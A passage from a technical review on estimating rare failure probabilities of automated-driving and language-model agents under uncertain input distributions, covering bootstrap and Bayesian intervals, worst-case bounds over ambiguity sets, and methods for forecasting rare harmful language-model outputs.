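Both intervals were meant to have 95 per cent coverage. The variance formula explains why coverage in the second column is so much lower. Ten thousand runs leave a simulation error of about 2.4 per cent. If the input error is 190, 60 or 19 per cent, an interval based only on the simulation error should contain the true failure rate about 2, 6 or 19 per cent of the time, respectively. More runs would reduce coverage further, to about 2 per cent with a million runs and 10,000 data points, because the interval would narrow around the same wrong estimate.

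The bootstrap interval for 100 data points is valid but, on average, 46 times as wide as the probability it estimates. An engineer could conclude from it only that the model needs more data.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the cut-in problem of Zhao and colleagues. They took 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 metres per second, fitted exponential distributions to the inverse gap and the inverse time to collision, and made 100,000 accelerated runs. Including input uncertainty raised the upper limit on the crash probability by a factor of roughly 1.5. A modest correction is expected when thousands of recordings are used to fit only two parameters.

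All 1,000 estimates reweight the stored runs, so they miss any kind of failure that those runs missed. Huang and his co-authors regard very large weights as a useful warning that the fitted model is unreliable, but the warning appears only if a stored run happens to get a very large weight. Huang, Lam and Liu showed that resampling can badly understate the uncertainty when the disturbances have heavy tails.

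### The Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes what is known before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the recordings to give the *posterior* $\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})$. Each draw from the posterior is a possible disturbance model with its own failure probability, so the failure probability has a posterior distribution too. Its average is the *predictive* failure probability:

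$$\bar\mu=\int\mu(p_\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta$$

Suppose that 100 observations happen to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Inserting these values into the bell curve gives the familiar $2.87\times10^{-7}$. With the standard vague prior, which is proportional to $1/\sigma$, averaging over all plausible bell curves produces a Student's t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, stretched by $\sqrt{1+1/100}$. Therefore

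$$\bar\mu=P\!\left(t_{99}>\frac{5}{\sqrt{1.01}}\right)\approx1.4\times10^{-6}$$

which is about five times the plug-in value. The slightly wider curves add more failures than the slightly narrower ones remove. The table shows how the gap closes if larger datasets have the same mean and standard deviation:

| Observations | Predictive failure probability | 95% posterior range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-9}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ |
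| 1,000 | $3.4\times10^{-7}$ | $9\times10^{-8}$ to $9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ to $4.2\times10^{-7}$ |

Some Bayesian estimates account for less uncertainty than this. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) replaces the observed share of failures, $n_f/n$, with the mean of a beta distribution, $(n_f+1)/(n+2)$. One of its examples uses 1,000 track tests with conditions drawn from a fitted distribution. The correction accounts for the limited number of tests, but not for the limited data behind the fitted distribution. Its uniform prior also gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure probability is below one in a million, so it is a poor choice for a very safe agent.

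### Reporting the average or the whole posterior

The predictive average is the right probability for a single event, such as the next cut-in. It also gives the expected number of failures in a fleet. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) write in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers can use average parameter values when there is enough data and the posterior is narrow. Otherwise they can show the epistemic uncertainty separately, which helps when explaining a risk to others.

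The average failure probability doesn't show how uncertain a fleet's total number of failures is. Under the posterior from 100 observations, a fleet that meets a million cut-ins has 1.4 expected failures. If the failure probability were known to be $1.4\times10^{-6}$, the chance of no failures would be 25 per cent and the chance of ten or more would be about two in a million. Under the full posterior, these chances are about 62 per cent and 3 per cent. Both outcomes are more likely because all the cars face the same unknown distribution of disturbances. If it is worse than the analyst assumed, it is worse for every car.

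The whole posterior also matters when the failure probability must be below a fixed limit. If the limit is $10^{-6}$, the plug-in value passes but the predictive average fails. The posterior gives a 73 per cent chance that the agent meets the limit. A regulator might accept that chance for a small trial but not for a national launch, and a developer could use it to decide whether to collect more recordings first.

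*Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) uses "robust failure probability" to mean the failure probability averaged over the parameter distribution. In other fields, "robust" often refers to the worst case, which can be far higher than the average.

### When the family is wrong

Huang and his co-authors state that their method assumes the chosen family of distributions contains the true one. The Bayesian calculation above makes the same assumption. Both describe uncertainty about the width of a bell curve, assuming the disturbances follow one.

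The resulting interval can be misleading, as the invented population of careful and reckless drivers shows. The true crash probability was $5.8\times10^{-6}$ per cut-in, but fitting a single exponential curve gave an estimate of $3.5\times10^{-7}$. With 12,304 recordings, the 95 per cent interval around that estimate would run from about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ to $4.6\times10^{-7}$. The true value is 13 times the upper limit, and more recordings would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

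One response is to average over several families. *Input distribution selection for simulation experiments* (2001) treats the choice of distribution and its parameters together. If the candidate families are $M_1,\dots,M_K$, then

$$\bar\mu=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(M_k\mid\text{data})\;\mathbb E[\mu\mid M_k,\text{data}]$$

The weight of a family depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicts all the recordings, which is determined mostly by ordinary driving. In large samples the weight is roughly proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$, where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. A family whose BIC is 20 points lower than another's is therefore about 22,000 times as probable. With the 173,692 cut-ins from Ann Arbor, an average log-likelihood difference of only 0.00006 per recording is enough to produce that gap. A family could get practically all the weight because it describes gentle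 cut-ins slightly better, and the averaged failure rate would then depend almost entirely on that family's tail.

The analyst can avoid this by comparing families that share the same centre and differ only in the tail. But then the data provide little information about the weights, so they stay close to the prior. Suppose a thin tail gives a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ and a heavy one $10^{-5}$. The average is $1.1\times10^{-6}$ if the heavy tail has a weight of 10 per cent, and $2\times10^{-7}$ if it has a weight of 1 per cent. Reporting both failure probabilities with their weights is more informative than reporting the average alone.

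### Expert judgement

Where recordings don't provide enough information to determine the weights or parameters, analysts may ask experts to estimate them. An expert's answers to different questions are usually related, and the calculation should preserve those relationships. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates risks from the misuse or failure of AI systems, does this by using a single expert's answers for all the values in each simulated draw.

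Suppose one expert thinks that 1 per cent of drivers are inattentive and that the agent crashes in 10 per cent of its encounters with them. Another thinks the figures are 0.1 and 1 per cent. Keeping each expert's answers together gives crash probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ per encounter, with an average of $5\times10^{-4}$. Combining one expert's answers with the other's as well lowers the average to $3\times10^{-4}$, but includes pairs of figures that neither expert believes. Either way, the spread reflects only the experts' disagreement and the doubts they express, so it can't account for a mistake that both share.

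### Methods for costly simulators

Reweighting takes little computation, but some parameter changes still require new simulations, for instance when the weights become too uneven. Testers then have to limit how many disturbance models they simulate.

The *cheap bootstrap* needs very few resamples. The analyst computes the failure probability for the original dataset and for, say, five resampled ones, and measures the typical distance $S$ between the resampled results and the original. The 95 per cent interval is the original estimate plus or minus $2.57\,S$. The multiplier comes from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five resamples give only a rough measure of the spread. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) replaces the fixed multiplier with one estimated by a further layer of resampling. A conventional version with 1,000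 outer and 1,000 inner resamples would need about a million simulator evaluations. The paper's version uses about five inner resamples, so it needs only several thousand evaluations. In theory, the gap between the claimed and actual coverage of a two-sided interval shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$.

These guarantees apply when the dataset is large enough for the errors to be roughly normal. The normal approximation is poor for a failure probability with a typical error of 190 per cent, and an interval around the estimate could extend below zero. Working with the logarithm of the failure probability would help.

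Another approach is to simulate a limited set of disturbance models and fit a *metamodel*, a fast statistical approximation of $\mu(\theta)$, to the results. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) runs the bootstrap on the metamodel and includes the metamodel's error in the interval. A fast approximation can also replace the simulator itself and predict the outcome of each run. Because such predictions are least reliable far from the training runs, *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) gives each input a probability of failure instead of a definite outcome, and averages these probabilities over the inputs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses only the simulation uncertainty. It criticises methods that use computationally intensive runs to train an approximation and can't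 reuse them in the final estimate.

For long trajectories, the closest recent work comes from chemistry. Moracchini, Pigeon and colleagues (2026), in *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics*, estimate how likely a molecule is to change shape when the forces between its atoms come from a fitted model. They simulate the rare change with one set of parameters and store the random kicks along each path. They then reweight the paths for other parameter values. In a faster approximation, the estimate changes by a factor of about

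$$\exp\big((\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}\bar s\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score over the paths that reach the new shape. (A further factor corrects for the starting points.) This is the score rule for failure probabilities, applied to whole trajectories.

The approximation was tested on butane, with a larger model of the forces treated as the truth and two smaller ones as imperfect copies. One copy gave nearly the right probability and the other was clearly wrong, but the range of probabilities from 2,000 sampled parameter sets included the true value in both cases. One simulation took about an hour on a graphics card, and computing the scores took another half hour. Each new parameter set then needed almost no further computation, which made the method about 1,000 times faster than running a simulation for every set.

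Moracchini and colleagues warn that the variance of full reweighting grows exponentially with the length of the path and the size of the parameter change. Their faster approximation is more stable but, like the score rule, can be inaccurate for large changes. The method has not yet been tested in a driving simulation, where a run may last hundreds of steps and the other drivers react to the agent.

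## Worst-case bounds over a set of disturbance models

Bootstrap intervals and Bayesian posteriors describe uncertainty within the families of distributions that the analyst has chosen. A worst-case bound can also cover models outside those families. The analyst defines an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal P$, a set of disturbance models considered possible, and looks for the highest failure probability in it:

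$$b=\sup_{p\in\mathcal P}\mu(p)$$

If the deployment distribution $p^*$ belongs to the set and the simulator is faithful, the deployment failure rate cannot exceed $b$. The analyst doesn't have to say how likely each model is.

Most ambiguity sets contain every model within a *radius* $\delta$ of the nominal model $\hat p$, according to some measure of the difference between distributions. The choice of measure can change the bound by a factor of thousands.

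### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if $\mu_0=\mu(\hat p)$ is the model failure rate, the bound is

$$b=\mu_0+\delta$$

The worst model moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from harmless disturbances to ones that cause failure. For the bell-curve agent that fails above 5, $\mu_0$ is $2.87\times10^{-7}$. A bell curve 10 per cent wider than the standard one lies at a distance of 0.046, so any set that includes it has a bound of at least 4.6 per cent. Under the wider curve itself, the agent fails with probability $2.7\times10^{-6}$.

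A more common measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$D(p,\hat p)=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}\right]$$

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that finding the worst model then comes down to solving an equation with one unknown. Suppose a model gives the failures a total probability of $b$. Its divergence is smallest if it multiplies the nominal probability of every failing disturbance by the same factor, $b/\mu_0$, and that of every harmless one by $(1-b)/(1-\mu_0)$. The largest affordable $b$ therefore satisfies

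$$b\ln\frac{b}{\mu_0}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-\mu_0}=\delta$$

The agent enters this equation only through $\mu_0$, so anyone can compute the bound from a published failure rate.

The 10 per cent wider curve has a divergence of 0.0097, just inside a radius of 0.01. Solving the equation with that radius gives $b=1.3\times10^{-3}$, almost 500 times the failure probability under the wider curve and 4,700 times the nominal value. Even a radius of $2.4\times10^{-4}$ allows a failure probability of $5.6\times10^{-5}$, about 200 times the nominal value.

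For small $b$, the left side of the equation is close to $b\,(\ln(b/\mu_0)-1)$. Moving a probability of 0.001 into the failure set therefore requires a divergence of only about 0.007, even though it makes the failing disturbances thousands of times more likely. The divergence depends on the size of that increase only through a logarithm, so making the agent safer hardly lowers the bound. If $\mu_0$ were $10^{-9}$ instead of $2.87\times10^{-7}$, the bound at radius 0.01 would still be $7.9\times10^{-4}$.

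Yet the same set leaves out some very small changes, because a model with finite divergence cannot give positive probability to anything that has probability zero under $\hat p$. For example, the hill-climbing controller of Sinha and colleagues failed only when the car had a small but nonzero starting speed. If the starting speed is always zero under $\hat p$, the Kullback-Leibler bound on the failure rate is zero at every radius.

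### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* avoids that problem by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its first-order form is the smallest average distance over all ways of moving it. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) derives the bound for a very wide range of models, including random processes that unfold over time.

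Let $c(x,F)$ be the distance from disturbance $x$ to the nearest disturbance that makes the agent fail. The cheapest way to create failures is to start with the disturbances closest to the failure set $F$ and move them just inside it, continuing until the average movement reaches $\delta$. If this uses up all disturbances within a distance $u$ of failure, then

$$\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[c(X,F)\,\mathbf 1\{c(X,F)\le u\}\big]=\delta,\qquad b=\hat p\big(c(X,F)\le u\big)$$

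The bound is the probability of an enlarged failure set under the nominal model, so it depends on how much probability lies near failure. An analyst can estimate this from nominal runs if they can compute each run's distance to failure. For a complete driving system, computing that distance would mean searching around each run for the smallest change that causes a crash.

In the bell-curve example, the 10 per cent wider curve is at a distance of 0.080 from the nominal curve. A radius of 0.080 is enough to move every value above 1.89 up to 5, so the bound is 2.9 per cent. If engineers improved the agent until it failed only above 10, the nominal failure probability would drop to $7.6\times10^{-24}$, but the bound would still be 1.1 per cent.

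In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed nominal models. With the ordinary distance, the worst-case probability of exceeding a high threshold $a$ approaches $\delta/a$, no matter how quickly the nominal tail falls. They conclude that Wasserstein bounds on tail probabilities are conservative.

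A limit on the largest movement is much stricter than a limit on the average movement. If an analyst knows that no value is wrong by more than 0.1, the worst case is that all values are 0.1 too low, and the failure probability is at most $4.8\times10^{-7}$. Such a limit could suit a sensor with a guaranteed maximum error, but not a population of drivers.

### Rényi divergences

Blanchet and Murthy's paper on extreme values shows that even very small Kullback-Leibler sets contain distributions with implausible tails. If the nominal model has a power-law tail, for example, the set includes distributions whose tails fall only as a power of the logarithm of $x$. They call worst-case analyses of this kind "neither useful nor interesting".

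Their alternative is the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(p,\hat p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb E_{\hat p}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Raising the likelihood ratio to a power makes very large ratios expensive. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula turns into the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For small failure probabilities, the bound is approximately

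$$b\approx\big(e^{(\alpha-1)\delta}-1\big)^{1/\alpha}\,\mu_0^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=2$, making the agent 100 times safer lowers the bound by a factor of 10.

Each set in the table is centred on the standard bell curve and is just large enough to contain a bell curve 10 per cent wider. The second-order Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared movement, so it gives more weight to long movements.

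| Measure | Radius | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.046 | $4.6\times10^{-2}$ |
| Wasserstein, first order | 0.080 | $2.9\times10^{-2}$ |
| Wasserstein, second order | 0.10 | $2.7\times10^{-3}$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0097 | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.023 | $8.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Rényi, order 5 | 0.13 | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ |

The order-5 bound is only twice the failure probability of the wider curve, but it depends on a strong assumption about the tail. The order-5 divergence is infinite for every bell curve more than 12 per cent wider than the standard one, so the set excludes those curves whatever its radius. At order 2, the same happens for curves more than 41 per cent wider.

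If the nominal tail is a power law with shape $\xi>0$, the worst-case tail in a Rényi set of order $\alpha$ has shape $\xi\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing $\alpha$ to match the confidence interval for the fitted shape. For example, if the estimate is 0.2 and the interval reaches 0.3, $\alpha$ would be 3. An exponential tail has shape zero, and multiplying by $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ leaves it at zero. A Rényi set around an exponential model therefore contains no power-law tails, which excludes the Pareto alternative for the Ann Arbor cut-ins.

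### Limits on the tail

An analyst can also define the set by properties of the distribution instead of its distance from a nominal model. The simplest version fixes the mean and the variance. If the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the probability that the disturbance is 5 or more is at most $1/(1+5^2)$, or 3.8 per cent. A distribution with two possible values, 5 and $-0.2$, reaches this bound.

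Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume that the density beyond some point $a$ is convex, meaning that it falls ever more gently. Normal, exponential and Pareto densities all have this property far enough out. The analyst estimates three numbers at $a$, where data are still available: the probability $\beta$ of exceeding $a$, the density $\eta$, and the rate $\nu$ at which the density falls.

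Lam and Mottet prove that for common targets, such as the probability of an interval, the worst tail consists of at most two straight lines, or is the limit of such tails. For the probability of exceeding a distant threshold, the density first falls along a line of slope $-\nu$ almost to zero. This takes up a triangle of area $\eta^2/2\nu$. The remaining probability can be spread thinly over values as large as one likes, so

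$$b=\beta-\frac{\eta^2}{2\nu}$$

The threshold does not appear in this formula. If an analyst knows that disturbances follow the standard bell curve up to 3 and that the density is convex beyond 3, the bound is $6.1\times10^{-4}$ whether the agent fails above 5 or above 50.

Some disturbances, such as braking, have a physical limit, which keeps the probability from moving so far out. With a limit of 10, the bound for the agent that fails above 5 drops to $3.4\times10^{-4}$, and with a limit of 6 it drops to $8.5\times10^{-5}$.

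Lam and Mottet tested their method on samples of 200 values from a log-normal distribution. They estimated the probabilities of intervals that usually contained few or no data, and compared the worst-case bound with the upper end of a 95 per cent interval from a fitted generalized Pareto tail. The table shows averages over 100 samples and how often each method covered the true value:

| Interval | True probability | Worst-case bound | Covered | Pareto upper limit | Covered |
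|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | $1.0\times10^{-2}$ | 94% | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $4.3\times10^{-3}$ | 100% | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.3\times10^{-3}$ | 100% | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 37% |

The worst-case bound is about 5 times the true probability near the data and about 660 times far from the data. The Pareto limit is closer on average but is too low in many samples. Lam and Mottet recommend the fitted tail to analysts who only need the order of magnitude, and their own bound to those who want a guarantee.

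Assuming a convex density is unsafe for some disturbances. For example, drivers who never look at the road could produce a separate bump far out in the distribution of reaction times, which a convex density rules out.

### Sets for single inputs and time steps

When a set of disturbance models is defined around the joint distribution of all disturbances in a long simulation, the worst model in the set can introduce dependence between them. Huang and colleagues, in their work on light and heavy tails, cite earlier research in which a single Kullback-Leibler set over all inputs led to a much heavier tail for this reason.

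The earlier agent that adds up 100 independent standard normal disturbances and fails when the sum exceeds 50 again has a nominal failure probability of $2.87\times10^{-7}$, so a radius of 0.01 around the joint distribution gives the same bound of $1.3\times10^{-3}$. If the set includes only models in which the disturbances are independent and share one distribution, the joint divergence is 100 times the divergence of a single disturbance. The same joint radius then allows each disturbance a radius of 0.0001, and the bound falls to about $5\times10^{-6}$. Most of that probability comes from a tiny chance that a single disturbance is nearly 60 standard deviations above its mean. If no disturbance can exceed 10, the worst case is only about double the nominal value.

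This improvement requires the inputs to be independent, which separate sets around each input do not guarantee. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) puts a Wasserstein set around the distribution of each variable. It extends the Makarov bounds, which limit the distribution of a sum of two variables when their separate distributions are known but their dependence is not. For example, an agent that fails when the sum of two standard normal disturbances exceeds 7.07 has a failure probability of $2.87\times10^{-7}$ if the disturbances are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the probability can reach $4.1\times10^{-4}$, about 1,400 times as high, even though the analyst knows both distributions exactly.

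Another option is to limit the error at each time step but let it depend on everything that has happened so far. If no disturbance is ever more than 5 per cent likelier than the nominal model says, given the current state and the past, then over $T$ steps

$$b\le1.05^{\,T}\mu_0$$

For 100 steps, the factor is about 130. Such a set allows weak correlations of any duration, but it can still exclude the errors that matter. For example, if the nominal model treats a detector's misses as independent with probability 0.05, but a miss is actually followed by another with probability 0.9, then a further miss is 18 times more likely than the model assumes.

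### Choosing the radius

A worst-case bound is only as credible as its radius. For a fitted family with $k$ parameters, standard likelihood theory offers one choice. If the family is correct, $2n$ times the divergence between the true and the fitted model approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of recordings. For two parameters and 95 per cent confidence, this gives

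$$\delta\approx\frac{3.0}{n}$$

A radius of 0.01 thus corresponds to 300 recordings, and a radius of $2.4\times10^{-4}$ to about 12,500, which is close to the number of lane changes in the bootstrap test of the cut-in model.

The theory behind the radius, and so its 95 per cent confidence, applies only to the family of bell curves. In that family, the worst distribution within a radius of 0.01 gives a failure probability of $3.1\times10^{-6}$, and the worst within $2.4\times10^{-4}$ gives about 1.5 times the nominal probability. The much larger bounds come from distributions of other shapes.

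The set may be too small for 300 recordings. Consider a distribution that exceeds 5 in 0.5 per cent of cases and otherwise looks like the standard bell curve. Its divergence is 0.044, far outside the radius of 0.01, yet 22 per cent of datasets of 300 recordings drawn from it would contain no value above 5. When 300 recordings contain no such value, the data alone support an upper bound of 1 per cent on its probability, at 95 per cent confidence, which is less optimistic than the Kullback-Leibler bound of 0.13 per cent.

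The same calculation for the piecewise cut-in model from Ann Arbor uses 18 parameters, 173,692 recordings and a crash probability of $7.4\times10^{-7}$. The radius is $8.3\times10^{-5}$ and the bound is $3.1\times10^{-5}$, about 40 times the nominal estimate. A tester could also run the simulated car through every recorded cut-in. If none caused a crash, the number of recordings would give an upper bound of $1.7\times10^{-5}$ on the crash probability, which is tighter and doesn't require a fitted model.

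For Wasserstein sets, any way of pairing values from the two distributions gives an upper limit on the distance between them, as Blanchet and Murthy note in their transport paper. If a more accurate sensor measured the same cut-ins as the test car's camera, the average difference between the two readings would give an upper limit on the distance between the distributions of measured and true gaps in the sample. The limit would not account for cut-ins that neither sensor recorded.

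### Useless pessimism or missing knowledge

A fair objection is that a bound thousands of times above the estimate doesn't help an engineer decide anything. An engineer who relied on a bound of $1.3\times10^{-3}$ would reject almost any agent and could barely tell a good one from an excellent one.

However, the worst model may be hard to rule out. The model that gives that bound puts 0.13 per cent of its probability above 5, so if it were correct, about two thirds of datasets with 300 recordings would contain no value that high. An analyst would need a reason other than the data to dismiss it. Physics may provide one for electronic noise, but it is plausible that a small group of drivers behaves quite differently from the rest, like the reckless drivers in the invented population.

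An insurance example in Blanchet and Murthy's transport paper shows a bound succeeding where the nominal model failed. An insurer wants to know how likely it is to run out of money. The nominal model approximates the total of all claims by Brownian motion, a random process with bell-curve steps, although the claims actually follow a power law. The researchers estimated the Wasserstein radius from the claims data and compared both results with an approximation that is accurate for large reserves:

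| Initial reserve | Nominal estimate, as a multiple of the reference | Worst-case bound, as a multiple of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 150 | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | 11 |
| 250 | $1.2\times10^{-12}$ | 11 |

The reserve needed to keep the probability of ruin below 1 per cent is about 60 under the nominal model and about 200 under the worst-case bound. The bound overestimated the probability of ruin by a factor of 11 to 15, but at large reserves the nominal model underestimated it by a factor of almost a trillion. The bound compares well here partly because the true claims had a heavy tail. If they had followed a bell curve, the same kind of bound could have been far too high.

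The calculation can be more useful in reverse, with the analyst finding the largest radius at which the agent still meets its target. For the bell-curve agent and a target of $10^{-6}$, the largest Kullback-Leibler radius is $5.4\times10^{-7}$, which corresponds to 5.6 million recordings under the two-parameter rule. Observing 3 million disturbances with none above 5 would establish the same limit directly. Without an assumption about the tail, fitting a model therefore doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

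The bounds can also help a developer decide what to investigate next. Going from 300 to 600 recordings lowers the Kullback-Leibler bound only from $1.3\times10^{-3}$ to $7.3\times10^{-4}$. Good evidence that the disturbances follow a bell curve would lower it to $3.1\times10^{-6}$ with the original 300 recordings.

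## Language-model agents and the assumed distribution of inputs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, for example to search the web, run code or edit files. For such an agent, the disturbances are the user's request and later messages, the files the agent finds and the responses of its tools. The nominal model $\hat p$ is a distribution over these. Evaluators rarely write this distribution down, and often it exists only as a list of test tasks.

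The agent also adds randomness of its own. A language model usually picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If $e(x)$ is the chance that the agent fails on input $x$, the failure probability is

$$\mu(p)=\mathbb E_p[e(x)]$$

### One failure in 10,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on each of 100 tasks and sees one failure. The usual 95 per cent interval for the failure rate is from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, but it applies only to further runs of the same 100 tasks, weighted equally. If the failure came from a task on which the agent fails 1 per cent of the time, and such tasks make up one in 1,000 real requests, those tasks contribute one failure per 100,000 requests.

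Repeating the runs adds no new tasks. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real use, they would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of use. Most test suites aren't random samples, because evaluators write tasks by hand or choose prompts that have caused trouble before. The failure rate in the suite can therefore be far above or below the rate in use. Weighting the tasks by exposure, as with traffic scenarios, would correct this only for the kinds of task in the suite.

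### Rare outputs under a known distribution

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by specifying the input distribution exactly. They asked how often a small language model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Their eight input distributions drew tokens independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produced English words according to their frequency.

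The researchers ran models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to obtain reference probabilities. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use 65,536 runs, in which plain simulation would produce any given one of these tokens less than once on average.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that raised the target token's score. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the network's internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial states, so the method does not have to find an input that produces the token, but it assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed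 by the decomposition. A fitted bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the known probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

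Parulekar and Liu's own method moves in stages through the network's internal states towards those that produce the token. It was less biased, but it relies on a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to those states, and they traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch in the distribution's tails. Their method did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model, while the decomposition did best when the score penalized underestimates much more.

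The input distribution in these experiments is known by construction, so they can measure how well each method estimates $\mu(\hat p)$. They don't measure how often users would trigger the output, because people don't choose each word independently of the others. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this limitation and add that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or many actions. They also suggest testing whether a model would ever do something catastrophic by using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. A positive probability of catastrophe under that distribution would show that dangerous inputs exist, but it would not be the failure rate in deployment.

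*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to complete answers to a given query. The proposal distribution comes from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The original model and the altered copy both assign a probability to every token, so the likelihood ratio can be calculated exactly. The nominal distribution of answers to a query is the same as in deployment, provided that the developer releases the same model with the same settings. The frequency of each query in real use is still unknown.

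### Forecasts from a small sample of queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be from a much smaller sample. They measure $e(x)$ for each query and convert it into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln e(x))$. Drawing on extreme value theory, they assume that for high scores

$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

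They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that the line fitted to 1,000 queries gives a failure probability $e$ of $10^{-6}$ for the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ for the most dangerous 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln e$ falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast failure probability is 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000 queries and 6.5 per cent for the worst of a million. With only ten points to fit, the typical error in the slope is about 45 per cent. An error of that size would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7 per cent to 0.5 or 12 per cent, depending on its direction.

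Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

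Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although many other answers could be equally harmful. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The sample and the simulated deployment came from the same query generator, so the experiments could not show what happens when users change their behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecasts. The first is that the tail of the scores stays on a straight line, which is not true of bell curves, power laws or distributions with an upper limit. The second is that the sample contains the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment. If a dangerous kind of task makes up one in 10,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment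 of 100,000 will contain about ten. The paper reports a case with natural prompts in which the highest deployment scores were above the fitted line.

Choosing the tail's shape from the data is also difficult. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes how small samples, scores with an upper limit and selectively chosen thresholds can each produce a false finding. With checks for all three, the tail shape of toxicity scores distinguished four language models no better than simpler statistics did.

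### Tests built from real conversations

An evaluator can also draw inputs from past use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with it.

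This resembles log replay, but it stops after one reply, so the new model's reply is never followed by a recorded user message that answered a different reply. Because it stops there, it can miss failures that develop over several exchanges, although adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the misbehaviour rates after release. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

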